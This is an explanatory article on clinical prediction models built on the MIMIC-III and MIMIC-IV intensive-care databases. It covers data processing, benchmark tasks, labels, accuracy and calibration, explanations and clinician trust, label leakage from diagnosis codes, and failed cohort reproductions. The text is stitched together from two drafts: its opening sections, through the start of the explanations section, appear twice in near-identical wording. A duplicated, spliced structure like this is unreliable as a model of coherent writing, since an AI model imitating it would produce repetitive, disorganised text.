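# AI in clinical diagnosis: validation on MIMIC-III, explanations and clinician trust

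## What do these models predict, and what data are they trained on?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event, such as dying in hospital or developing sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) in the next few hours. Software that shows clinicians such an estimate, an alert or a recommendation is called clinical decision support. Intensive care suits this work because its patients are very ill and staff take measurements around the clock. Much of the research relies on one public database, MIMIC-III, which holds de-identified records of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Developers often add an explanation to the prediction, such as a bar chart of the measurements that raised or lowered the predicted risk, hoping to help clinicians judge when to believe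 it.

Many steps separate a patient's pulse from that bar chart, and several involve choices that a clinician would not guess from looking at the screen.

### From the bedside to the screen

Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with pneumonia. At 14:00 her monitor shows a heart rate of 112, and at 14:06 a nurse confirms it. In MIMIC-III, this becomes one row in a table of about 331 million. According to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, the row contains identifiers for the patient, hospital admission, intensive-care stay and nurse, the times of the observation and confirmation, the value and its unit, and an item number for the kind of measurement. The row doesn't include the words "heart rate", so a researcher has to look up the item number in a separate dictionary table. In *d items*, a copy of such a dictionary on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, item 220045 is heart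 rate in beats per minute.

Most prediction models cannot use rows in this state, because the measurements come at irregular times and one quantity may appear under several item numbers and in several units. Researchers therefore run a conversion program first. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) is an open-source pipeline that turns raw vital signs and laboratory values into hourly series. Another program comes from *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to provide a benchmark so that teams could compare their models on the same patients and tasks. The journal version (Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2019) lists eight item numbers for weight alone, with values in kilograms, ounces and pounds.

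The benchmark keeps 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, glucose and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness). For the neural networks, the program divides the stay into one-hour intervals. If an interval contains several heart rates, the program keeps the last one. If it contains none, the program copies the previous value forward, or, if nobody has measured the variable yet, fills in a preset "normal" value, which is 86 for heart rate. A parallel series of ones and zeros, called the mask, marks which values are real measurements. Each hour becomes 76 numbers, so the woman's first 48 hours become a grid of 48 × 76 = 3,648 numbers. The researchers then add a label, which is 1 if she died before leaving hospital and 0 if she did not. The grid and the label together make one training example.

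The model turns the grid into a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, computes a weighted sum of the inputs, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training searches for weights that keep the total penalty over all the examples small. The usual penalty, log loss, is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] for a patient with label y, so a predicted risk of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the patient dies and 2.30 if she lives. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), neural networks that process the hours in order and carry a running summary from each hour to the next. The LSTMs performed better than the linear models on every task, although for death in hospital the advantage was statistically significant for only three of the six LSTM versions.

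Before training, the developers set aside some patients for testing (15% in this benchmark). They split the data by patient rather than by stay so that no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

In a hospital that adopted the model, the same steps would run on live data. At hour 48, a screen might show a 31% risk of death with the explanation underneath. If the hospital had set its alert threshold at 30%, the risk might appear in red. But most studies in the field develop models without evaluating them prospectively, meaning on patients who arrive after the model is finished, according to *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, a review of randomized trials by Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026).

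### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) give the standard description of the database in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. Their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled the data from the hospital's routine records, none of which were collected specially for research. Anyone may apply to use the database after completing a course on research with human participants and signing an agreement not to try to identify patients.

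MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult patients (aged 16 or over), with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive-care stays. The paper's text describes the last figure as hospital admissions, but its breakdown by care unit shows that the figure counts stays. The database also includes 7,870 newborns, whom models for adults leave out. The adults' median age is 65.8 years, and their median length of stay is 2.1 days in intensive care and 6.9 days in hospital. Each admission has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements.

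Of the 49,785 admissions, 5,748 (11.5%) ended in death. The rate varied widely by unit. It was 14.5% for admissions through the medical intensive care unit and 4.6% for those through the cardiac surgery recovery unit, where many patients presumably come after planned operations. A model can therefore predict death to some extent just by inferring which type of unit a patient is in.

The data are stored in 26 linked tables. Some track the patient through admissions, transfers between beds and discharge. Others hold the bedside chart, laboratory results, microbiology cultures, prescriptions, fluids in and out, procedures, free-text notes and radiology reports. Diagnoses are recorded as ICD-9 codes (the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases), which the hospital also uses for billing. The tables contain what staff and machines recorded, including mistakes. The release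 notes to *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) list errors that the curators found and fixed, such as some laboratory results that mixed percentages with counts and a component of the coma score that was off by one for some patients.

To protect privacy, the curators removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shifted each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200 by a random offset chosen for that patient. The shift preserves the intervals between a patient's events, the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. Somebody admitted on a Tuesday evening in February 2007 might appear on a Tuesday evening in February 2143, and an antibiotic first given three hours later would still appear three hours later. For patients over 89, the curators also shifted the date of birth, so their ages appear as more than 300 years, and a careless programmer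 will train a model on these false ages. Two patients with admissions dated 2143 may have been admitted years apart, and researchers cannot tell from the dates alone whether a stay took place in 2002 or 2012.

The successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital and overlaps MIMIC-III for the years 2008 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which runs to 2022 and is much larger, with 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive-care stays. Many of these people never entered intensive care, because the database also includes everyone who came to the emergency department. It adds hospital-wide records of clinicians' orders and of the drugs nurses actually gave, whereas a prescription shows only what was requested. It also restores approximate dates by giving each patient an "anchor year" in shifted time and a matching three-year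 band in real time. If a patient's anchor year is 2158 and the band is 2011 to 2013, events dated 2158 in that patient's record happened between 2011 and 2013. This lets researchers at least train on earlier patients and test on later ones.

MIMIC-III is still in use. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on it in October 2026 and tested them on later MIMIC-IV patients and on eICU, a database from many American hospitals.

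### What the labels record

*Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of research using the MIMIC databases, lists death, length of stay, readmission and complications as the usual prediction targets. The benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues has four tasks.

| Task | When the model predicts | What the label records | Size and event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Once, 48 hours into the stay | Death before hospital discharge | 21,139 stays; 13.2% died |
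| Deterioration | Every hour from the fourth hour | Death within the next 24 hours | 3.43 million hours; 2.1% positive |
| Length of stay | Every hour from the fourth hour | Remaining time, in ten ranges | 3.45 million hours |
| Diagnosis labels | After the whole stay | 25 groups of billing codes | 41,902 stays; about 4% to 42% by condition |

The task of predicting death excludes stays shorter than 48 hours, which removes half of the benchmark's 42,276 stays, including those of everyone who died in the first two days. This is defensible because a model that needs 48 hours of data cannot make predictions for those patients. However, the score measures performance only on patients still in intensive care on the third day, who die more often (13.2%) than MIMIC-III admissions in general.

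The deterioration task predicts death within 24 hours. Clinicians who worry that a patient is deteriorating usually mean failing breathing or falling blood pressure, and they want to act in time. MIMIC-III has no column for this, so Harutyunyan and colleagues used death as a stand-in, which they acknowledge departs from the core meaning of the term. If a patient's heart stops and the team revives her, she counts as a negative example as long as she lives through the following day, even though a warning would have been useful.

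Sepsis onset, probably the most popular target outside this benchmark, is similarly hard to label because clinicians don't record the moment it begins. Researchers use a rule to estimate it, commonly based on an order for antibiotics and a blood culture close together in time, along with a worsening score for organ function. Changing the rule changes the estimated onset, by hours in some patients. The benchmark includes a label for septicemia, but it only indicates that the code appears on the bill for that admission.

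A diagnosis is a judgement about what is wrong with a patient now, made to decide on treatment. The diagnosis labels in MIMIC-III are ICD-9 codes, which apply to the whole hospital admission and have no time attached, so they do not show when a condition began or when a doctor recognized it. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore gave their models data from the entire stay to predict which conditions were present. That is a reasonable way to classify records, but a model that needs the complete record of a stay cannot help diagnose the patient during it. AUROC (a measure of ranking, discussed below) ranged from 0.91 for acute stroke and related disease to 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure, the most common label, perhaps because a chronic condition under treatment has little effect on the 17 bedside variables the models used.

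Predicting death avoids the coding problem, because there is seldom doubt about whether a patient died. But a risk of death is not a diagnosis. A patient with a 31% risk could have pneumonia or a clot in the lung, and may or may not be treatable. The outcome also depends on the care that followed. If treatment saved a severely ill patient, she appears in the training data as a survivor, so the model estimates the risk of death under the treatment that this hospital usually gave.

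Newer work tends to be more explicit about when each prediction is made. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), for example, defines four tasks on MIMIC-IV. Its models predict whether a patient will die, at the time of admission, and whether the patient will be readmitted, at the time of discharge, for both the intensive care unit and the hospital. They use only the events recorded up to the time of prediction.

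### Measures of accuracy

Among 1,000 patients like those in the benchmark's death-prediction task, 130 will die. If the model raises an alert for every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold, it might flag 91 of the 130 who die and 87 of the 870 who survive.

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flags, here 91 out of 130, or 70%. Specificity is the share of survivors that it does not flag, 783 out of 870, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 91 out of 178, or 51%. Clinicians experience the positive predictive value because they see the alerts but not the full set of patients.

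Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. In the hourly deterioration task, about 2% of the hours are positive, or 20 in every 1,000 predictions. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the model flags 14 of those 20 positives and 98 of the 980 negatives, so only one alert in eight is correct.

All three numbers change with the threshold. Most papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The example has 130 × 870 = 113,100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and an AUROC of 0.87 means the model ranks 87% of them correctly.

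The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it cannot detect wrong probabilities. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though a patient correctly given a risk of 40% would now be given 20%. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients given a risk of 10% have the event, and likewise at other levels. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked calibration with plots and found that their LSTMs were reasonably calibrated for death in hospital, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk. A simple correction after training can usually fix that sort of error if local data are available to fit it. A model can also be well calibrated but useless for telling patients apart, as it would be if it gave everyone in this population a risk of 13%.

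A model with a high AUROC and decent probabilities can still make bad errors on individual patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted hourly predictions from their best deterioration model, which had an AUROC of 0.91, for 100 patients who died. The predicted risk rose days before death for many of them, but only in the last few hours for many others. For a few, it was still not high in the final hour of life.

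The choice of performance measure is therefore a medical matter as well as a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on this choice. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), warns that poorly performing models can lead to wrong decisions that harm patients and raise costs.

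### Explanations, trust and reliance

Some models need no separate explanation because their own structure shows how they reach a prediction. These models are called inherently interpretable. Early warning scores, which many hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, are one example. They give points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can add the points up by hand and see where the total came from. Logistic regression is a borderline case. It is only a weighted sum and usually counts as interpretable, but the version in the benchmark has 714 inputs (six statistics over seven stretches of time for each of 17 variables), and I doubt that seeing all the weights would help anyone at a bedside.

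## What do these models predict, and what data are they trained on?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of an event, such as dying before leaving hospital or developing sepsis (organ failure triggered by an infection) in the next few hours. Software that shows clinicians such an estimate, an alert or a recommendation is called clinical decision support. Intensive care suits these models because its patients are very ill and staff measure them around the clock. Much of the research relies on one public database, MIMIC-III, which holds de-identified records of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Developers often add an explanation to the prediction, such as a bar chart of the measurements that raised or lowered the risk, hoping it will help clinicians know when to believe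 the prediction.

Many steps turn a patient's pulse into the bar chart on a clinician's screen, and several involve choices the clinician would not guess.

### From the bedside to the screen

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is admitted to intensive care with pneumonia. (She is fictional, but the database fields and processing steps are real.) At 14:00 her monitor shows a heart rate of 112, and at 14:06 a nurse confirms it. In MIMIC-III, this measurement is one row in a table of about 331 million. According to MIMIC's *The chartevents table*, the row contains identifiers for the patient, the hospital admission, the intensive-care stay and the nurse, an item number for the kind of measurement, the times of observation and confirmation, the value and the unit. The row doesn't include the words "heart rate", so a researcher has to look up the item number in a separate dictionary table. In Hugging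 Face's *d items*, a copy of such a dictionary on a dataset-sharing site, item 220045 is heart rate in beats per minute.

Most prediction models cannot use these raw rows, because the measurements come at irregular times and one quantity may be recorded under several item numbers and in several units. Researchers therefore run a conversion program first. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019) is an open-source pipeline that turns raw vital signs and laboratory values into hourly series. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) presented another program in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, to give teams a common benchmark for comparing models on the same patients and tasks. In the journal version, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) report that weight alone has eight item numbers, with values in kilograms, ounces and pounds.

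The benchmark keeps 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, glucose and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a bedside score of consciousness). For the neural networks, the program divides the stay into regular intervals. If an interval contains several heart rates, the program keeps the last one. If it contains none, the program copies the previous value forward, or fills in a preset "normal" value (86 for heart rate) if there is no earlier measurement. A parallel series of ones and zeros, called the mask, marks which values are actual measurements. Each hour becomes 76 numbers, so the woman's first 48 hours become a grid of 48 × 76 = 3,648 numbers. One training example consists of this grid and a label, which is 1 if she died before leaving hospital and 0 if she did not.

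The model turns the grid into a probability. Logistic regression, the simplest common method, computes a weighted sum of the inputs, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training searches for weights that keep the total penalty over all the examples small. The usual penalty, log loss, is −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if she lives. For a predicted risk of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 if she dies and 2.30 if she lives. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), neural networks that process the hours in order and carry a running summary from each hour to the next. The LSTMs beat the linear models on every task, although for death in hospital the advantage was statistically significant for only three of the six LSTM versions.

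Before training, the developers set aside some patients for testing, 15% in this benchmark. They split the data by patient rather than by stay, because otherwise a model could be tested on a patient whose other stays were in its training data.

A hospital that adopted the model would run the same steps on live data. At hour 48, a screen might show a 31% risk of death, perhaps in red because the hospital had set its alert threshold at 30%, with the explanation underneath. However, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in their review of randomized trials, *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, remark that most studies in the field develop models without evaluating them prospectively, that is, on patients who arrive after the model is finished.

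### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) is the standard description of the database. Their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled it from the hospital's routine records, which were not collected for research. Anyone may apply to use it after completing a course on research with human participants and signing an agreement not to try to identify patients.

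MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adult patients, 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive-care stays. (The paper's text describes the last figure as hospital admissions, but its breakdown by care unit shows that the figure counts stays.) Adults are patients aged 16 or over; the database also includes 7,870 newborns, whom models for adults leave out. The adults' median age is 65.8 years, and their median stay is 2.1 days in intensive care and 6.9 days in hospital. Each admission has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements.

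Of the 49,785 admissions, 5,748 (11.5%) ended in death. The death rate differed widely between units, so the unit alone helps predict death. The rate was 14.5% for admissions through the medical intensive care unit and 4.6% for those through the cardiac surgery recovery unit, where many patients presumably come after planned operations.

The data are in 26 linked tables. Some track the patient through admission, transfers between beds and discharge. Others contain the bedside chart, laboratory results, microbiology cultures, prescriptions, fluids in and out, procedures, free-text notes and radiology reports. The diagnoses are ICD-9 codes (the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases), which the hospital also uses for billing. Staff and machines recorded all of this, and the records include their mistakes. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2016) list errors they fixed in the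 release notes to *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*. For example, some laboratory results mixed percentages with counts, and one component of the coma score was off by one for some patients.

To protect privacy, the curators removed names, addresses and other identifiers and shifted every date. They moved all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, which puts the stay somewhere between 2100 and 2200. The offset preserves the intervals between events, the time of day, the day of the week and roughly the season. A patient admitted on a Tuesday evening in February 2007 might appear on a Tuesday evening in February 2143, with the first antibiotic still given three hours after admission. For patients over 89, the curators also shifted the date of birth, so their ages appear as more than 300 years and can end up in a model's input if a programmer doesn't correct them. Because each patient has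 a different offset, two patients with admissions in 2143 may have come years apart, and a researcher cannot tell from the dates alone whether a stay took place in 2002 or 2012.

MIMIC-III's successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital and overlaps it for the years 2008 to 2012. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1, which runs to 2022 and is much larger, with 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalizations and 94,458 intensive-care stays. Many of these people never entered intensive care, because the database also includes patients who came only to the emergency department. It adds hospital-wide records of clinicians' orders and of the drugs patients actually received, which can differ from those prescribed. It also shows roughly when each patient was treated, by matching an "anchor year" in the patient's shifted dates to a three-year range of real dates.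 If the anchor year is 2158 and the range is 2011 to 2013, events recorded in 2158 happened between 2011 and 2013. This lets researchers train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

MIMIC-III is still in use. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on it and tested them on later MIMIC-IV patients and on eICU, a database from many American hospitals. Testing on eICU is external validation, which means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), a review of work on these databases, describes external validation as still quite rare.

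### What the labels record

According to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, these models usually predict death, length of stay, readmission and complications. The benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues has four tasks.

| Task | When the model predicts | What the label records | Size and event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Once, 48 hours into the stay | Death before hospital discharge | 21,139 stays; 13.2% died |
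| Deterioration | Every hour from the fourth hour | Death within the next 24 hours | 3.43 million hours; 2.1% positive |
| Length of stay | Every hour from the fourth hour | Remaining time, in ten ranges | 3.45 million hours |
| Diagnosis labels | After the whole stay | 25 groups of billing codes | 41,902 stays; about 4% to 42% by condition |

The task of predicting death in hospital excludes stays shorter than 48 hours and stays with missing data, which leaves half of the benchmark's 42,276 stays. Patients who died in the first two days are therefore left out. This choice is defensible, since a model that needs 48 hours of data can't help them. But the resulting score applies only to patients who are still in intensive care after two days, 13.2% of whom die in hospital, compared with 11.5% of all adult admissions.

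The deterioration task is to predict whether a patient will die within 24 hours. When clinicians worry that a patient is deteriorating, they mean problems such as failing breathing or falling blood pressure, and they want to act in time. MIMIC-III has no column for this, so Harutyunyan and colleagues used death as a stand-in, and they acknowledge that it departs from the core meaning of the term. Under this label, a patient whose heart stops and whom the team revives counts as a negative example if she lives through the following day, even though a warning would have been very useful.

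Sepsis onset, a popular target outside this benchmark, poses a similar difficulty because clinicians don't record the moment it begins. Researchers infer that moment using a rule, commonly based on an order for antibiotics and a blood culture close together in time, along with a worsening score for organ function. A different rule can give a different onset time. The benchmark does include a label for septicemia, but it only indicates that the code is among the billing codes for that admission.

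Doctors diagnose what is wrong with a patient now so they can decide on treatment. An ICD-9 code in MIMIC-III applies to the whole hospital admission and has no time attached, so it does not show when the condition began or when a doctor recognized it. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore gave their models the entire stay before asking which conditions were present. That is a reasonable way to sort records, but a model that needs the complete record of a stay cannot help diagnose a patient during it. The results also varied a lot between conditions. On the AUROC, a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.91 for acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly strokes) and 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure, the most common label. Perhaps a chronic condition under treatment has little effect on the 17 bedside variables the models used.

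Predicting death avoids the coding problem, because death is seldom in doubt, but it does not provide a diagnosis. A clinician who sees a 31% risk of death still doesn't know whether the patient has pneumonia or a clot in the lung, or whether any treatment would help. Whether a patient dies also depends on the care she receives. If treatment saved a desperately ill patient, the training data record her as a survivor, so the model estimates the risk of death under the treatment that this hospital usually gave.

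Some newer work is more explicit about timing. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) defines four tasks on MIMIC-IV, two for the intensive care unit and two for the hospital. In each setting, the model predicts at admission whether the patient will die and at discharge whether the patient will be readmitted, using only events up to that point.

### Measures of accuracy

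In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients like those in the benchmark's mortality prediction task, 130 will die. The model raises an alert for every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold. It might flag 91 of the 130 who die and 87 of the 870 who survive.

Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flags, here 91 out of 130, or 70%. Specificity is the share of survivors that it does not flag, 783 out of 870, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 91 out of 178, or 51%. Clinicians on the ward mostly experience the positive predictive value, because they see the alerts.

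Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the event is. In the hourly deterioration task, about 2% of hours are positive, or 20 in every 1,000 predictions. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model flags 14 of those 20 positives along with 98 of the 980 negatives, so only one alert in eight is correct.

All three numbers change with the threshold, so many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing one. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The example has 130 × 870 = 113,100 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.87 means that the model puts 87% of them in the right order.

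The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient correctly given a risk of 40% would now be given 20%. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a risk of 10%, about 10% have the event, and likewise at other levels. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked calibration with plots and found that their LSTMs were reasonably calibrated for death in hospital, while logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk. They add that a standard correction after training can fix this. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that gives every patient a risk of 13% is well calibrated on this population but cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

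A model with a high AUROC can still be badly wrong about individual patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted the hourly predictions of their best deterioration model, which had an AUROC of 0.91, for 100 patients who died. The predicted risk rose days before death for many patients, but only in the last few hours for many others, and for a few it was still not high in the final hour.

The choice of performance measure is as much a medical matter as a statistical one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give guidance on it in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). In the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), they warn that poorly performing models can lead to wrong decisions that harm patients and raise costs.

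### Explanations, trust and reliance

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning that their own structure shows how they reach a prediction, so they need no separate explanation. Early warning scores, which hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, apply simple thresholds to a few vital signs. A nurse can work one out by hand and see where the total came from. Logistic regression is a borderline case. It is only a weighted sum and usually counts as interpretable, but the version in the benchmark uses six statistics over seven stretches of time for each of 17 variables, which makes 714 inputs. Anyone can inspect the weights, but few people could use that many at a bedside.

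An LSTM or another large network is too complex to understand by reading its parameters, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which a second procedure computes after training. Many of these are attributions, which assign each input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. SHAP, the method behind many of the bar charts, works this way. The second procedure can go wrong independently of the model, so faithfulness matters, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Plausibility is how right the explanation looks to a clinician. A chart that attributes a prediction to a high lactate level will look right to most intensive-care doctors, whether or not the model used lactate.

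Explanations can also cover either the whole model or a single prediction. An explanation of the whole model might rank age as the most important input, averaged over thousands of patients. For one patient at a given hour, though, falling blood pressure may contribute most to the prediction and age hardly at all. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) explains single predictions on MIMIC-III. Its model uses measurements and written notes from the first 48 hours, and the explanation shows how much each kind of data contributed to each patient's prediction. A doctor at the bedside needs the explanation of the single case, while someone deciding whether to buy the system probably wants to know about the whole model.

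Trust is a clinician's attitude toward a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what the clinician does with the system's advice. A doctor may rate a system highly and never change a decision because of it, or call it unreliable and still order the test it suggests. More reliance is not always better, because reliance is appropriate only when the clinician follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. The tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias. An explanation that raises trust in all advice, right or wrong, could easily make this bias worse.

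A hospital that gives clinicians a model and its explanations is relying on three separate claims: the model is accurate on the hospital's own patients and record system, the explanations are faithful to the model, and clinicians make better decisions with both than without them. A good AUROC on MIMIC-III is only partial evidence for the first claim, because the data come from one hospital in Boston. It is not evidence for the second, because a model can rank patients well even when the explanation shown with its score is wrong about how the model produced that score. The third claim can be false even when the other two are true, if doctors overrule the model in the cases it gets right.

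## Why can a high score on MIMIC-III be misleading?

Before training a model on MIMIC-III, researchers choose which columns it receives, which patients to include and when it makes its prediction. These choices can change the AUROC as much as the choice of model does, and some produce a score the model could never reach in clinical use. The clearest example is giving the model inputs that already contain the outcome it is supposed to predict.

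### Data from after the prediction

Label leakage occurs when a model uses information that gives away the outcome and would not yet exist at the time of prediction. Diagnosis codes in MIMIC easily cause it because they have no timestamps. Suppose the fictional woman with pneumonia dies on her sixth day, and a model has to estimate her risk of death at hour 24.

| When | What happens | Does the entry exist at hour 24? |
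|---|---|---|
| Two years earlier | Coders file the diagnoses from a previous admission | Yes |
| Hour 0 | She enters intensive care, aged 71 | Yes |
| Hours 0 to 24 | Nurses and monitors record her vital signs | Yes |
| Hour 3 | A doctor orders antibiotics and a blood culture | The orders do; the culture result does not |
| Hour 23 | A nurse draws blood, and the laboratory reports the result at hour 25 | No, although the sample dates from hour 23 |
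| Day 4 | She goes into septic shock | No |
| Day 5 | Her heart stops, the team revives her, and her family and doctors agree on palliative care | No |
| Day 6 | She dies | No (this is the label) |
| After the stay | Coders assign pneumonia, septic shock, cardiac arrest and palliative care to the admission | No |

A researcher can join the codes in the last row to the first 24 hours of measurements without getting an error message. At hour 24, the model then receives a column that records a cardiac arrest on day 5.

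Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well a model can do on diagnostic codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, covering 2008 to 2019, and withheld vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. They trained three common kinds of model to predict death in hospital: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones). On held-out patients, the AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for the random forest. Published models that used the same data plus much else from the record had scored lower.

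The codes with the most weight explain why. In the logistic regression, cardiac arrest had an odds ratio of about 220, meaning that the code multiplies the odds of death by about 220 if the other codes stay the same. A patient's risk of 1% would rise to 69%. The odds ratio was 113 for brain death, which is a way of dying rather than a predictor of it, and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. Subdural hemorrhage with deep coma had the highest odds ratio, 390, but its confidence interval ran from 29 to 5,284. The random forest relied most on palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status, and do-not-resuscitate status also ranked first in XGBoost.

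Oddly, a superficial injury of the cornea ranked 17th for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. But this kind of ranking doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the prediction, and sedated patients also get scratched corneas when their eyes don't close fully, so the code could equally indicate a sicker patient.

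The AUROC of 0.976 isn't comparable with scores from the MIMIC-III benchmark. About 2% of these admissions ended in death (the paper gives 8,573 deaths in its abstract and 8,417 in its results), and most of the patients were far from dying, which makes ranking easier than in an intensive care unit. The team also didn't train an ordinary model with and without the codes, so we don't know how much the codes add when vital signs are already included. The experiment does show that a model can get close to a perfect AUROC without any measurements from the stay.

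To find out how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues reviewed the 100 prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV with the most citations per year in a November 2024 Google Scholar search. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during a hospital admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission as inputs. According to the documentation of both databases, these codes are assigned after discharge.

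That 40.2% counts studies that used the codes, but how much the codes distorted their results probably varies a lot. A code for diabetes usually records something the staff knew on the first day, while a code for cardiac arrest may record something they learned later. Ramadan and colleagues accept that clinicians know about many chronic conditions from earlier visits, but MIMIC keeps only the final list of codes and doesn't show when each one was added. They also suspect that studies on private hospital data are at least as bad, but say they have no evidence for this.

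Filtering by time is difficult. Some hospital data flag conditions that were present on admission, but this doesn't solve the problem because coders set the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend filtering by the time an entry reached the record system rather than the time of the event it describes. The two may be minutes apart for a heart rate and hours apart for a laboratory result. Codes from earlier admissions may be usable, provided nobody edited them later in a dispute with an insurer. Ramadan and colleagues also want each paper to state where every class of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

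### Rebuilding the published cohorts

Even without leakage, an AUROC measures performance on a particular group of patients, and readers often can't tell which group. In *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017), Johnson, Pollard and Mark, who all helped create MIMIC-III, tried to reconstruct the groups used in 28 published studies. These studies included 38 experiments that predicted death using MIMIC-III or its predecessor, MIMIC-II. For each experiment, they followed the paper's description of its patients to try to extract the same cohort from MIMIC-III, which contains the MIMIC-II patients.

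In half of the experiments that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt, the number of patients differed from the published number by 25% or more. The largest gap was 11,767 patients: a 2015 study by Ghassemi and colleagues reported 10,202, while the rebuilt cohort had 21,969. Death rates differed too. Grnarova and colleagues (2016) reported that 12.1% of patients died within a year of leaving hospital, but the rebuilt figure was 24.6%. Johnson and colleagues think the original study left out patients who died in hospital, a rule that may have seemed too obvious to the researchers to write down.

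Other papers didn't state the minimum length of stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult or how readmissions were handled. "Medical intensive care patients" can mean patients in the medical unit's beds or patients under the medical service's doctors, which are different groups. One of the rebuilt cohorts closest in size to the original was for a study by Hug and Szolovits (2009), with 10,066 patients in the paper and 10,696 in the rebuilt version, because Hug had described the cohort at length in a PhD thesis. But the death rates were still 17.0% in the paper and 6.4% in the rebuilt version. Only 3 of the 28 papers had published code.

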